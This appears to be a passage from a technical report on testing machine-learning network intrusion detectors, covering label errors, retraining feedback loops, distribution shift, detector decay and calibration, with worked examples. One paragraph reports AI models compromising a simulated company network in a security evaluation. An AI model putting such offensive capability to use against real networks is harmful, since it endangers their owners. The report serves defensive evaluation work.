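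The corrected result still depends on a choice about how to label failed attempts. Engelen and colleagues counted them as benign in this test, which makes sense for a detector that judges each flow alone. But a defender might well want to know that an infected machine is trying to reach its controller, even if it fails. The missed detections of the US Army's Panoptic Junction raised the same question of what to count as an attack.

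*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (2022) describes attacks that the dataset's makers carried out but mislabelled. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the checks to that dataset's successor, CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* (Flood, Engelen and colleagues, 2024) then examined seven popular datasets by hand and found doubtful design choices in all of them. In one of them, ToN-IoT, 55% of the working flows in the denial-of-service class were DNS requests, which are routine lookups of a site's address. In CSE-CIC-IDS-2018, whole stages of an infiltration attack were labelled benign.

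Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 research papers that relied on these datasets and concluded that almost all had used mislabelled or unclear data. They reran one published method, CADE, which is designed to recognise attacks unlike those in its training data. With corrected data, its score for an unfamiliar password-guessing attack fell from 0.87 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while its scores for two other attacks barely changed. Label errors can therefore affect some results much more than others, and readers cannot tell which ones from the published figures alone.

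Later researchers have worked around the errors in different ways. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) used the corrected CICIDS2017 and still had to remove duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. Only 104 of the remaining 1.7 million flows were web attacks, and the study left out two attack types because they had just 36 and 11 flows. *Evaluating Tabular Representation Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) dropped one server's traffic from another dataset because of known labelling problems. When teams clean the data differently, their results are no longer comparable. *Lost in Translation* (2026) describes a related problem with datasets on the sharing site Kaggle, where the data's origin can be unclear.

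Even rare label errors matter when a requirement is strict. Suppose a test set has one million flows labelled benign, and 100 of them are really attacks. A perfect detector would raise an alert on all 100, and the test would record a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. The limit for the example network is about 1 in 100,000, so the perfect detector would fail. To check this limit, testers need benign labels that are wrong much less often than once in 100,000 flows, or they must investigate each apparent false alarm before counting it.

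### Why misses are harder to count

Analysts can investigate apparent false alarms because the detector lists them. If they check 200 randomly chosen alerts and find that 40 are real, precision is about 20%, give or take six percentage points. Their verdicts may be wrong, as some were in the study by Moosmann and colleagues.

No such list exists for misses. Suppose the detector on the example network catches 90 of the day's 100 malicious flows. The other ten are among the almost 10 million flows that raised no alert. An analyst picking from these at random would have to check a million, on average, to find one miss. At five minutes each, that would take about 40 working years.

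A smaller random check would reveal little. Checking 10,000 silent flows would take more than 800 hours and have a 99% chance of finding no attacks. Finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 silent flows are malicious. That still allows for about 3,000 missed flows a day, thirty times the total number of malicious flows the network carries in a day.

Defenders usually discover missed intrusions through some other event, such as a warning from an ally, stolen files appearing online or a search by a Cyber Protection Team. They are therefore more likely to discover intruders who made a mistake or did visible damage, and may never count one who quietly reads email for two years.

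### Counting unlabelled traffic as benign

The effect of treating unknown flows as benign depends on how the labelled attacks came to have labels. The simplest case is one in which every attack has the same chance c of receiving a label, regardless of what it looks like or whether the detector catches it. Assume also that no benign flow carries an attack label. An alert then counts as correct only if it is a real attack and has a label, so

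measured precision = c × true precision

The detection rate on labelled attacks is unbiased, because the labelled attacks are a random sample of all attacks:

share of labelled attacks caught = share of all attacks caught

Suppose that 20 of the example network's 100 malicious flows have labels, so c is 20%. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks and raises 100 false alerts produces 190 alerts, 90 of them real, so its true precision is 47%. On average, only 18 of those alerts would have labels, so the tester would report a precision of 9.5%, count 172 false alerts instead of 100, and reject a detector that meets the limit. The measured detection rate, 18 out of 20, would be correct, although a sample of 20 leaves wide uncertainty.

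Training on such data has a similar effect. A classifier that learns to separate labelled attacks from everything else estimates the chance that a flow has a label, which is c times the chance that it is malicious. If the model fits well, its scores rank flows correctly but are too low. With c at 20%, no score would exceed 0.2, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. Dividing the scores by c fixes this, as does choosing a lower threshold.

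The correction requires a value for c, the fraction of attacks that are labelled, which can't be determined from the labels alone. Twenty labelled attacks could be a fifth of 100 or all of 20. One way to estimate c is to find flows that are certain to be attacks and see what fraction have labels. Those flows have a probability of 1 of being malicious, so an accurate classifier's score for being labelled equals c. But if analysts label the most certain-looking attacks most often, the estimate will be too high. Carefully checking a random sample avoids that problem but takes analysts' time.

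### When an older detector supplies the labels

Labeled data is seldom a random sample, because most labels begin with an alert from the detector already running. Suppose the old detector caught 60 of 100 malicious flows and analysts confirmed all 60. A new detector catches 57 of those and 10 of the other 40. Its measured detection rate is 95% (57 of 60), but its true rate is 67% (67 of 100).

The test can also underestimate a detector. A new detector that caught 30 of the original 60 attacks and 38 of the other 40 would have a true detection rate of 68%, slightly better than the detector above, but the test would give it 50%. Its 38 new finds would also count as false alarms unless someone investigated them. The old detector would score 100% on labels that came from its own alerts, so no replacement could beat it on that test, however many new attacks the replacement found.

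The problem grows if each detector trains on the alerts of the one before. *Risks of Using Network Intrusion Detection Systems as a Source of Training* (2026) describes how missed attacks enter the training data as legitimate traffic, so the next model learns to ignore them. In a pessimistic case, each new model catches 95% of the attacks its predecessor caught and no others. If the first model catches 60% of all attacks, the eleventh catches about 36%, but each new model still has a measured detection rate of 95% because it is tested against its predecessor's alerts.

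A real decline may be less steep. Models sometimes recognise attacks that resemble labelled ones, and red teams and incident reports add labels from outside the feedback loop. But an attacker can also speed up the decline by first sending harmless traffic that resembles the planned attack, so that the next round of training treats it as normal. The same paper discusses several defences, including methods for positive-unlabelled data and filters that discard low-confidence labels. These filters remove some errors but also keep the training data close to what the old detector already recognises.

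*Methodology for the Detection of Contaminated Training Datasets* (Medina-Arco, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2024) describes how an unlabelled attack in the training data affected a detector. The study used the UGR'16 traffic dataset and KitNET, an anomaly detector that assumes its training data are free of attacks. In late May 2016, a botnet became active on the internet provider's network where the traffic was recorded, but the dataset's labels did not identify it. The researchers trained KitNET on traffic from different months and tested it on traffic from July and August, when the dataset's makers had staged their own attacks.

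| Training months | Attacks caught | Botnet attacks caught | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | 66% | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| March to May | 23% | 1% | 87% | 98% |

Adding May almost eliminated botnet detection. Other changes in May's traffic may have contributed, since KitNET also became somewhat worse at detecting other attacks, but botnet detection fell by far the most. The detector lost two thirds of its detections while precision fell by only three percentage points, so an operations centre that judged it by its alerts would have seen almost no change.

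### The Locked Shields audit

Locked Shields is a cyber-defence exercise organised by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence. In 2017, each team tried to keep a fictional country's networks running. *Detecting Network Intrusion Beyond 1999* (Klein, Bhulai and colleagues, 2018) uses a record of one team's traffic to study detection with incomplete labels. One author worked at the Dutch Ministry of Defence.

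The record contained 15,369,736 connections. The researchers used a partial list of malicious addresses to label 8,442 connections, or 0.055%, as attacks. The status of every other connection was unknown. They randomly split the data into 70% for training, 15% for choosing settings and 15% for the final test, and compared two main models.

One model was a gradient boosting machine, a classifier that combines many small decision trees. It needs examples of both classes, so the researchers treated all unknown connections as benign. The other was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then rebuild it. The researchers trained it only on the unlabelled connections. Unusual connections are harder to rebuild, so a large error suggests an anomaly.

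The classifier did far better than the autoencoder when judged by the known attacks. It scored 0.993 on a measure where 1 means that all known attacks rank above everything else. The autoencoder scored 0.176, and a random order would score about 0.05. To find all the known attacks in the test data, a defender would have had to search the top 1.4% of connections ranked by the classifier, or the top 25% ranked by the autoencoder.

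A cybersecurity expert on the research team then examined a sample of 500 test connections from the 6% with the largest autoencoder errors and another of 1,000 from the remaining 94%.

| Sample | Malicious | Undecided | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from the top 6% | 54 | 119 | 327 |
| 1,000 from the other 94% | 1 | 13 | 986 |

The expert found 55 intrusions. The classifier had flagged four of them, while the autoencoder had caught 54 at the threshold Klein and colleagues chose. Four of the 54 intrusions in the top sample already had labels, so the classifier may have caught only intrusions that were known beforehand.

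The labelling method probably explains much of the classifier's failure. Because the data were split at random, connections from the same malicious addresses appeared in both the training and test sets, and the classifier could do well by recognising connections like those it had already seen. It had also learned to treat intrusions from any other address as benign. If the labelled attacks had been a random sample of all attacks, the classifier should have detected labelled and unlabelled attacks at about the same rate. It gave labelled attacks an average probability of 0.98 but detected only 7% of the intrusions in the audit, so the labelled attacks were clearly not typical.

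### Reweighting the results

Klein and colleagues reported a detection rate of 98% (54 of 55) for the autoencoder. That calculation weights every audited connection equally, although the expert examined a much larger share of the top 6% than of the rest. The reweighted figures below were calculated from the paper's published counts and do not appear in it.

The test data had 2,305,368 connections. The expert checked about one in 277 of those in the top 6% and found 54 intrusions, which represent about 14,900. The expert checked only one in 2,167 of the rest and found a single intrusion, which represents about 2,200. This suggests a total of about 17,100 malicious connections, or 0.74% of the traffic, which is about 13 times the share that had labels.

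The autoencoder's detection rate then falls from 98% to about 87%. This result depends heavily on one intrusion in the larger sample, because it represents so many unexamined connections. The classifier still did badly by the same calculation. It flagged only 0.067% of the test connections, so even if every flag was correct, it caught at most about 9% of the estimated intrusions. A lower threshold might have caught more.

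The 87% figure is very uncertain. Finding one intrusion in 1,000 connections gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.003% to 0.56% for the true rate. This alone puts the autoencoder's detection rate between about 55% and almost 100%. If the expert had checked 10,000 connections from the lower group and found ten intrusions, the range would have narrowed to about 79% to 94%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in the top group.

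The expert could not judge 132 cases, more than twice the number of confirmed intrusions. The result depends heavily on how these cases are counted, and a larger sample would not resolve them.

| Treatment of undecided cases | Malicious share of traffic | Autoencoder's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All benign | 0.74% | 87% |
| All malicious | 3.4% | 61% |
| Malicious only in the top 6% | 2.2% | 96% |
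| Malicious only in the other 94% | 2.0% | 33% |

The detection rate could therefore be anywhere from about 33% to 96%, before accounting for sampling error. For the lowest figure to be correct, every undecided connection with a high anomaly score would have to be harmless and every one with a low score an attack. This is unlikely, but the audit doesn't rule it out. Precision is also uncertain. Klein and colleagues reported 14%, which matches 54 out of 381 and so excludes the undecided cases. Across all 500 connections in the top sample, precision could be anywhere from 11% to 35%.

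The judgements also came from one person. A second expert might have resolved some doubtful cases or disagreed about some clear ones. Still, the audit changed the study's conclusion, because without it the classifier would have looked nearly perfect.

### Getting more from a small audit

Stratified sampling, which means checking more of the connections that are likely to be malicious and then weighting the results, can help an audit of silent flows find far more misses for the same effort. Suppose that eight of the example network's ten missed flows are among the 10,000 silent flows with the highest scores. An analyst who checked 2,000 of these at random would find between one and two misses on average. If the analyst instead drew the 2,000 from all silent flows, they would find a miss only once in about 500 audits.

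The other two missed flows have low scores and lie among almost 10 million others. They are the detector's worst errors, and this method is unlikely to find them. If the auditors ignore that group, their estimate covers only near misses, but if they sample it lightly, as in the Locked Shields study, finding a single missed flow can change the estimate greatly. Choosing flows by the scores of a different kind of detector could help, provided that it does not miss the same attacks.

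Auditors can also combine their checks with a model's predictions for the flows they did not check. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this. To estimate the share of alerts that are real, for example, the auditors average the model's predictions over all the unchecked alerts. They then measure the model's average error on a random sample of checked alerts and correct for it:

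estimate = average prediction on unchecked alerts + average of (verdict − prediction) on checked alerts

Suppose a detector raises 40,000 alerts in a year and analysts check 400 of them at random. A separate model predicts that 30% of the unchecked alerts are real. It predicts 31% for the checked alerts, but only 24% of those turn out to be real. The model therefore overestimates by about seven percentage points, and subtracting that from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 23% for the unchecked alerts.

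With the 400 verdicts alone, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 4.2 percentage points. Combining them with the model's predictions reduces the margin to about 2.5 points if the differences between verdicts and predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the predictions have one of 0.35. Analysts would have to check about 1,150 alerts to get the same margin without the model.

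The method works even if the model is inaccurate, because the audit corrects the model's average error, but a poor model can make the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the predictions and choosing the weight from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which applies the idea to judging the output of language software, gives a formula in which a weight of zero uses only the human verdicts and a weight of one matches the original method. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed weight.

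*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) requires that the model was not trained on the audited cases and that the audited and unaudited cases come from the same distribution. Alerts that analysts chose to open because they looked serious do not meet the second requirement, and neither does an audit from headquarters used to correct predictions for a deployed brigade. For cases where verdicts are so scarce that the same ones must both train the model and correct its predictions, Zrnic and Candès (2023) offer a version of the method in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. They found that it gives more precise results than setting aside part of the labelled data for training.

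These methods work well for estimating precision, because real attacks are common enough among alerts to appear in a modest sample. They help much less with estimating missed attacks. If 1,000 randomly chosen flows that raised no alert contain no attack, the correction cancels almost everything the model predicted and the estimate is near zero. The usual formula may then also give a very small margin of error, because the sample hardly varies, even though ten malicious flows a day could still be passing unnoticed.

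## How traffic and attacks shift between networks and over time

Even with perfect labels, a detector's test results apply to another network or a later month only if the two settings are alike in the ways that affect the detector. Some differences cause many more false alarms, and others cause the detector to miss attacks. A change only in how common attacks are does not affect the false-alarm rate or the miss rate.

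### Four kinds of shift

Let x stand for the features of a flow, and let y be 1 if the flow is malicious and 0 if it is benign. The traffic on a network has a joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of features and label. It can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is the mix of traffic regardless of label, and P(y | x) is the chance that a flow with features x is malicious or benign. P(y) gives the share of flows in each class, including the prevalence of malicious flows, and P(x | y) is the distribution of features within each class. A shift is a change in any of these between the test data and the live data.

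| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed inputs (covariate shift) | The mix of traffic | The chance that a flow with given features is malicious | A unit deploys, and its traffic moves from office cables to satellite links |
| Changed prevalence (prior shift) | The share of flows that are malicious | What malicious and benign flows each look like | A crisis begins, and an adversary launches ten times as many attacks |
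| Changed meaning (concept shift) | The chance that a flow with given features is malicious | The mix of traffic | An intruder starts using the help desk's remote-administration tool |
| New attack types | What malicious flows look like | What benign flows look like | An adversary hides commands to its malware inside position reports |

A detector can exceed its false-alarm limit when the mix of traffic changes, even if the same kinds of flow are still harmless or malicious. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless reconnection attempts. At headquarters, these attempts make up 10,000 of the 10 million daily flows and cause 100 false alerts a day. If the unit deploys and they grow to a fifth of the same daily total, they cause 20,000 false alerts a day.

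Changed prevalence affects calibration as well as precision. The odds that a flow is malicious are multiplied by the same factor as the odds for the whole network:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

If attacks become ten times as common, a flow whose correct score was 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9) should now score about 0.53 (odds of 10 to 9). If the model still scores it 0.1, software that blocks traffic above 0.5 will let it through, although it is now more likely to be malicious than not. Correcting the scores is simple arithmetic if the new prevalence is known, but incomplete labels make the prevalence hard to estimate.

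A shift is harder to correct when traffic that looks the same becomes more or less likely to be an attack. Suppose a help desk runs 200 remote-administration sessions a day, all legitimate. An intruder then steals a password and runs 20 of the 200. The probability that such a session is malicious rises from 0 to 0.1, but the detector's score doesn't change because the flow records look the same as before. No threshold on that score can separate the intruder's sessions from the rest. Flagging all 200 sessions would add 180 false alerts a day, which exceeds the example network's allowance of 100. A defender would need other evidence, such as who was on shift.

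For new attack types, the damage depends on how common they are and how well the detector happens to recognise them. If a share w of attacks is new, d is the detection rate for familiar attacks and u is the rate for new ones, then

overall detection rate = (1 − w)d + wu

If a detector catches 95% of attacks of known types and 20% of attacks of new types, and new types make up 30% of all attacks, it catches 72.5% overall. Testers can measure the detection rate for known types from past attacks, but they cannot directly measure the rate for new types before those attacks appear.

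Real deployments usually combine several of these shifts. A burst of repeated connection attempts suggests a scanner at headquarters but a dropped link in the field, so moving a detector from one to the other changes both the mix of traffic and what some of it means. The sensor can also change. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) treats a change in the feature schema, the list of measurements and their names, as a separate source of drift. Its two datasets came from the same flow-recording program, but only 24 column names matched at first. Aligning the names recovered 45 shared features. A software update on a military sensor could cause the same mismatch without any change in the traffic.

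### Gradual, abrupt and chosen change

Traffic at a fixed site changes gradually as staff come and go and administrators update software. Defenders can often keep up by retraining the detector on recent data, if they have labels for it. An abrupt change of domain, such as a move from a garrison to a field network, leaves no time for retraining because the detector has to work on the new traffic from the first day, before anyone has labelled it.

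An adversary's choices differ from both because the adversary can base them on the detector's weaknesses. Suppose a detector catches 95% of campaigns that use one tool and 40% of those that use another. If nine campaigns in ten use the first tool, the overall detection rate is 89.5%. If attackers discover the difference and all switch to the second tool, the rate falls to 40%, even though neither tool is new. In deliberate evasion, attackers exploit the detector's weaknesses more directly by altering their traffic to fool the model.

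AI changes how quickly attackers can do this. The AI-driven attacks that the US cybersecurity agency warned of in November 2026 use familiar techniques, so they mainly raise the prevalence of attacks and alter timing features. But there is also reason to expect attack behaviour to change faster. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run and did original security research, although they had some extra starting access and faced no active defenders.

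### Decay rates and shelf life

In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study commissioned by the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined network intrusion detection and malware identification. They found distribution shift in the datasets for both tasks and concluded that the recency of training data matters as well as its quality. If only recent data are useful, developers have less to train on, which limits how well the detector can perform.

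Segmentation tests have been recommended for every AI-based security system. These tests can show how quickly performance falls as data age. Testers use this to estimate a data decay rate and then a shelf life, which is how long the system can run before it needs complete retraining. The shelf life is therefore specific to a particular system and its data.

A simple version divides a year of labelled traffic into months, trains the detector on January and tests it on each later month. If the detection rate starts at d₀ and loses a fraction r of its value each month, then after m months it is d₀(1 − r)^m. It reaches the lowest acceptable rate, L, after

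shelf life = ln(L / d₀) / ln(1 − r)

The example network needs a detection rate of at least 90%. The table applies the formula to three invented detectors.

| Starting detection rate | Monthly decay | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 5.4 months |
| 95% | 2% | 2.7 months |
| 99% | 1% | 9.5 months |

None of the detectors would stay above 90% for the full year, although a detector that falls below 90% late in the year can still average 90% overall. False alarms need a separate calculation. If a detector starts at 50 false alarms a day and that number grows by 10% a month, it passes the limit of 100 after about seven months. The detector needs retraining when it breaks either limit.

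The decay rate is hard to measure. With 20 campaigns a month and a true detection rate of 95%, chance typically moves the monthly result by about five percentage points, enough to hide a one-point decline. The formula also assumes a smooth decline, so it cannot predict a sudden one. Steier and colleagues addressed their advice mainly to larger organisations, such as headquarters, that have the computing power and staff to update their systems regularly. A deployed unit with a weak satellite link may have a detector that decays just as fast and no easy way to replace it.

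Steier and colleagues also recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which needs no labels. It measures the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in two sets of data. If 30% of old flows and 75% of new ones last less than a second, the gap is at least 0.45. The test can confirm that traffic has changed, but it does not measure how many more attacks the detector will miss.

### Traffic over a decade

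Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022), in *AnoShift*, tested anomaly detectors on traffic recorded at Kyoto University between 2006 and 2015. They trained each detector on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested it on other traffic from those years and on two later periods. Their measure, the area under the curve or AUC, is the chance that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random normal connection, so guessing would give 50%. These are three of the eleven detectors:

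| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest (random decision trees) | 86% | 75% | 27% |
| Deep SVDD (a neural network) | 93% | 87% | 35% |
| Autoencoder (a neural network) | 81% | 44% | 20% |

A test on the original years alone would have made all three look useful. By 2014 they were worse than guessing, because attacks in the last two years resembled the normal traffic of the training years more closely than normal traffic from those last two years did. Another detector's performance on normal traffic, measured monthly, declined slowly for several years and then dropped suddenly. One likely cause is a rise in DNS requests from 4% of traffic in 2013 to 37% in 2014. A decay rate estimated before 2013 would not have predicted the sudden drop.

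It is unclear how far these results apply to a military network. The recordings came from 348 honeypots, decoy machines meant to attract attackers, and almost 90% of the traffic counted as anomalous. *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) points out that the dataset's creators never explained its shifts. The jump in DNS requests may therefore reflect a change in how people used the network or in how the university set up its decoys.

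*MAWIFlow Benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2025), from the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, uses ordinary traffic from a link between Japan and the United States. Its samples, from January 2011, 2016 and 2021, contain about three million flows each. On the 2021 data, a random forest had an AUC of 0.90 when trained on 2021 traffic and 0.61 when trained on 2011 traffic. The AUC of a neural network that reads sequences fell less, from 0.89 to 0.79.

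The forest trained on 2016 traffic had an AUC of 0.55 on the 2021 data, even lower than the forest trained on 2011 traffic. (The paper's text gives the training year as 2021, but the forest trained on that year scored 0.90.) Newer training data did not help here, and no single decay rate would fit both results.

The MAWIFlow labels come from four kinds of automatic detector, and any flow that none of them flagged counts as benign. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect changes in how those detectors behaved. The mix of benign and anomalous flows is also very different from a military network's. The published scores imply that about three quarters of the 2021 flows were labeled anomalous, and that the forest wrongly flagged about a third of the rest even when trained on data from the same year. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026)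 describes the general trade-off with real traffic like this, which contains natural drift but has incomplete labels because of privacy constraints.

A later version of the benchmark covers 2007 to 2024 and tests models only on years after their training period. *MAWIFlow benchmark* (Schraven, Windmann and Niggemann, 2026) reports that every model lost substantial performance on those later years. Training on two or three years of traffic best balanced initial accuracy with long-term robustness. This fits the finding by Steier and colleagues that recency matters, since adding older traffic eventually stopped helping.

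Other data suggest that models go out of date much sooner. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025) cites a five-year traffic study by Viegas and colleagues in which conventional models became much less effective about two weeks after training. Because published results differ this much, a defence organisation cannot rely on them and has to measure how long its own models stay effective.

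### Locked Shields from one year to the next

Exercises provide evidence closer to military use. Leoste (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Deep Learning and Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, used data from Locked Shields, the NATO cyber-defence exercise. Leoste trained a random forest and a neural network on traffic from the exercise's 2023 Partners Run, which contained more than 16 million flows. The thesis reports F1, which combines precision and detection rate:

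F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

Both models scored above 99% on the 2023 data. Leoste then used about 16 million flows from the 2024 run to test models trained in 2023, with and without features based on the time between packets. The false-alarm rates in this table were calculated from the thesis's published results, and the 2023 rates are approximate.

| Test data | Model | Flows detected | False-alarm rate | F1 |
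|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Neural network | 99.82% | 0.01% | 99.87% |
| 2023 | Random forest | 99.52% | 0.0004% | 99.76% |
| 2024, no timing features | Neural network | 47.69% | 14% | 13.78% |
| 2024, no timing features | Random forest | 1.18% | 0.17% | 2.20% |
| 2024, with timing features | Neural network | 35.23% | 6.5% | 18.42% |
| 2024, with timing features | Random forest | 12.06% | 0.5% | 18.41% |

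On the example network, the forest's 2023 false-alarm rate would produce about 40 false alerts a day, well within the limit of 100. Its 2024 rate with timing features would produce about 50,000 a day. The failure was hard to see from accuracy alone. Without timing features, the forest was 97.30% accurate on the 2024 data, slightly below the 97.43% that a detector would have scored by never raising an alert.

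The network, the attacks and the prevalence of malicious flows all changed between the two years. Malicious flows fell from roughly a tenth of the 2023 test data to 2.6% of the 2024 data, which lowers F1 even if a detector's error rates stay the same. But the lower prevalence explains little of the forest's collapse, because the forest with timing features would still have scored only about 21% at the 2023 prevalence. The neural network would have scored about 36%, twice its actual result but still far below 99%.

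Leoste also handled missing values differently in the two years. The 2024 analysis left out every flow with a missing value, which removed about a fifth of the data, including almost 100,000 malicious flows. Results on the omitted flows could have been better or worse. These rates are measured per flow, so the forest might have caught more than 12% of campaigns.

Earlier research on the exercise focused on command-and-control traffic, the connections through which an intruder directs compromised machines. *Machine Learning-based Detection of C&C Channels* (2019) used Locked Shields as its main case. In *Towards Generalizing Machine Learning Models to Detect Command and Control Attack Traffic* (2023), Gehri, Meier and colleagues studied how to make machine-learning detectors work beyond the data they were trained on. Leoste cites their warning that timing features can mislead a detector when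 the network's infrastructure changes.

The time between packets depends on the link as well as on the program that sends them, so a model may learn the delays of one network and treat them as signs of an attack. Leoste concluded that timing features nevertheless helped both models in 2024, and F1 rose for both. But with timing features, the forest detected ten times as many malicious flows and raised three times as many false alarms, while the neural network halved its false alarms and lost about a quarter of its detections. Whether these changes are improvements depends on how much harm missed attacks and false alarms each cause.

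The yearly fall may be larger in an exercise than at a fixed military site, because organisers can redesign the network and the attack plan together, whereas a headquarters keeps most of its machines and habits from year to year. The exercise might understate the change for a unit that moves from its garrison to a radio network in the field, since both years' traffic came from the same series of exercises. Attacks were also thousands of times as common in the 2024 data as on the example network.

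A better test would separate the effects of new attacks from those of a changed network by running last year's attacks on this year's network and this year's attacks on a copy of last year's. If only the new attacks escaped detection, retraining on new benign traffic would not help. For detectors that trace how programs and files on a computer affect one another, *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) similarly calls for final tests under both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, each with benign activity and attacks. Current datasets in that field cover short periods around the attacks, and one has gaps of up to 8.5 days, so a recording fault can look like a change in behaviour.

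### When confident scores become wrong

Software that acts on a confidence threshold also needs confidence scores that stay calibrated on new data. *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* (Alalawi, 2026) tested this with three common kinds of classifier on two public datasets. NSL-KDD is derived from a 1998 simulation of traffic on a US Air Force base, and its official test set contains 17 attack types missing from its training set. UNSW-NB15 has the same nine attack families in its training and test sets.

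Alalawi measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's stated confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. An error of 0.2 means the stated confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average. The table gives the range across the three classifiers.

| Dataset | Held-back training data | Official test set |
|---|---|---|
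| NSL-KDD (new attack types) | 0.000–0.007 | 0.170–0.209 |
| UNSW-NB15 (same attack families) | 0.011–0.030 | 0.025–0.068 |

On NSL-KDD, the classifiers confidently labeled many attacks as benign. One of them, XGBoost, correctly identified 83% of denial-of-service attacks but only 8% of remote-to-local attacks, in which an outsider gains access to a machine. An average across all attacks would have hidden much of this difference.

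The size of the shift did not explain the difference in calibration error well. Alalawi trained a model to distinguish training flows from test flows, and it scored 0.87 on NSL-KDD and 0.81 on UNSW-NB15. A score of 0.5 would mean that the model could not distinguish them. The datasets have different features, so these scores are only roughly comparable. Still, calibration error differed far more between the datasets than these scores did, which suggests that what changes in the traffic matters more than how much it changes.

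A second experiment tested this by removing one attack family at a time from the UNSW-NB15 training data. For six of the seven families tested, the detector still flagged at least 98% of the attacks. For fuzzers, which send a program random input to find weaknesses, detection fell from 90% to 40%, and the detector's average confidence that these attacks were benign was 59%. Fuzzers were also the hardest family to distinguish from benign traffic. The experiment cannot show that this resemblance caused the failure, but it is a reason to worry about intruders who live off the land, whose traffic also looks benign.

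*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* reports a more severe failure on CSE-CIC-IDS-2018. The study scored models by macro-F1, the average F1 across benign traffic and 14 attack types. Models scored about 0.8 when the test set was a random sample, and did equally well when they trained on the earliest 60% of each attack type and tested on the rest. The same models scored about 0.02 when a single date separated training from test data, because seven attack types appeared only after that date.

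New attack types therefore caused most of the harm in that dataset, and the passing of time caused little, though the recordings cover only ten days. The score of 0.02 probably overstates the problem for a defender, because macro-F1 counts an unfamiliar attack flagged under another attack's name as an error, even though the alert would still reach an analyst. Alalawi's experiment counted such alerts as successes, which may partly explain why scores for most unfamiliar families were so much higher there. The labels in CSE-CIC-IDS-2018 also contain known errors.

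Recalibrating the scores with labelled data from the new setting can reduce calibration error. In Alalawi's tests, 100 labelled flows from the new setting reduced XGBoost's error on NSL-KDD from 0.206 to 0.047, while recalibrating with data from the old setting did not reliably reduce the error and sometimes increased it. But the 100 flows included at most eight of the 17 new attack types, so the result provides little evidence about the others. Recalibration also failed to restore detection of the withheld fuzzers, and the detection rate afterwards was 34%.

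Much of the practical benefit of recalibration came from moving the threshold. When the penalty for a missed attack was ten times that for a false alarm, applying the threshold suited to calibrated probabilities to XGBoost's original scores gave an average penalty of 1.65 per flow. Recalibration reduced this to 0.13, as did keeping the original scores and choosing a new threshold from the same labelled data. A detector that only has to raise alerts may therefore need a new threshold more than it needs accurate probabilities. Software that blocks traffic when a score reaches 0.95 also needs accurate probabilities.

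However, good calibration does not prove that a detector works in its new setting. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* also tested a forest trained on the 2018 data against two days of denial-of-service traffic from 2019. The forest initially did worse than chance on both days. After recalibration with the first 10% of each day's flows, its calibration error fell to 0.11 or less on both. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its ability to separate attacks from benign traffic rose to 0.71 on one day but only 0.26 on the other, a difference that the calibration errors did not reflect.

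These repairs also depend on labels that a newly deployed unit would struggle to collect. The 10% samples contained more than 100,000 flows each. Even Alalawi's sample of 100 included 57 attacks, because it matched the test set's proportions. Analysts labelling random flows on the example network would have to check about 5.7 million to find 57 attacks.

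## What unlabelled traffic can and cannot show about a new network

A newly deployed brigade can record millions of flows on its first day, long before analysts have labelled any of them. Its commander wants to know whether a detector that passed its tests at headquarters will also work on the new network. The unlabelled traffic shows how many alerts the detector raises, but estimating how many attacks it misses also requires an assumption about how the new network resembles the old one.

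### Two networks with identical traffic

Suppose that on each of two field networks, A and B, one computer contacts an outside server every 15 minutes. On network A, the contacts come from a maintenance script that an administrator installed. On network B, they come from an implant, which is malware that checks in for an intruder's instructions. The implant's author has copied the script's timing and message sizes. All other traffic is benign and the same on both networks, so their flow records are identical.

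A detector that flags these contacts raises 96 false alerts a day on network A, nearly the whole of the example network's allowance of 100. A detector that ignores them misses the intruder on network B. The argument that unlabelled traffic cannot settle the matter has four premises:

1. A method for judging the detector has labelled data from headquarters, unlabelled traffic from the new network and nothing else.
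2. Those data are the same whether the new network is A or B.
3. A method that has the same data gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer if it uses random numbers.
4. The correct answers differ, because a detector that ignores the contacts misses nothing on A and misses an intruder on B.

So no such method can be right about both networks. Recording traffic for another month would not help, because the extra flows would be identical too.

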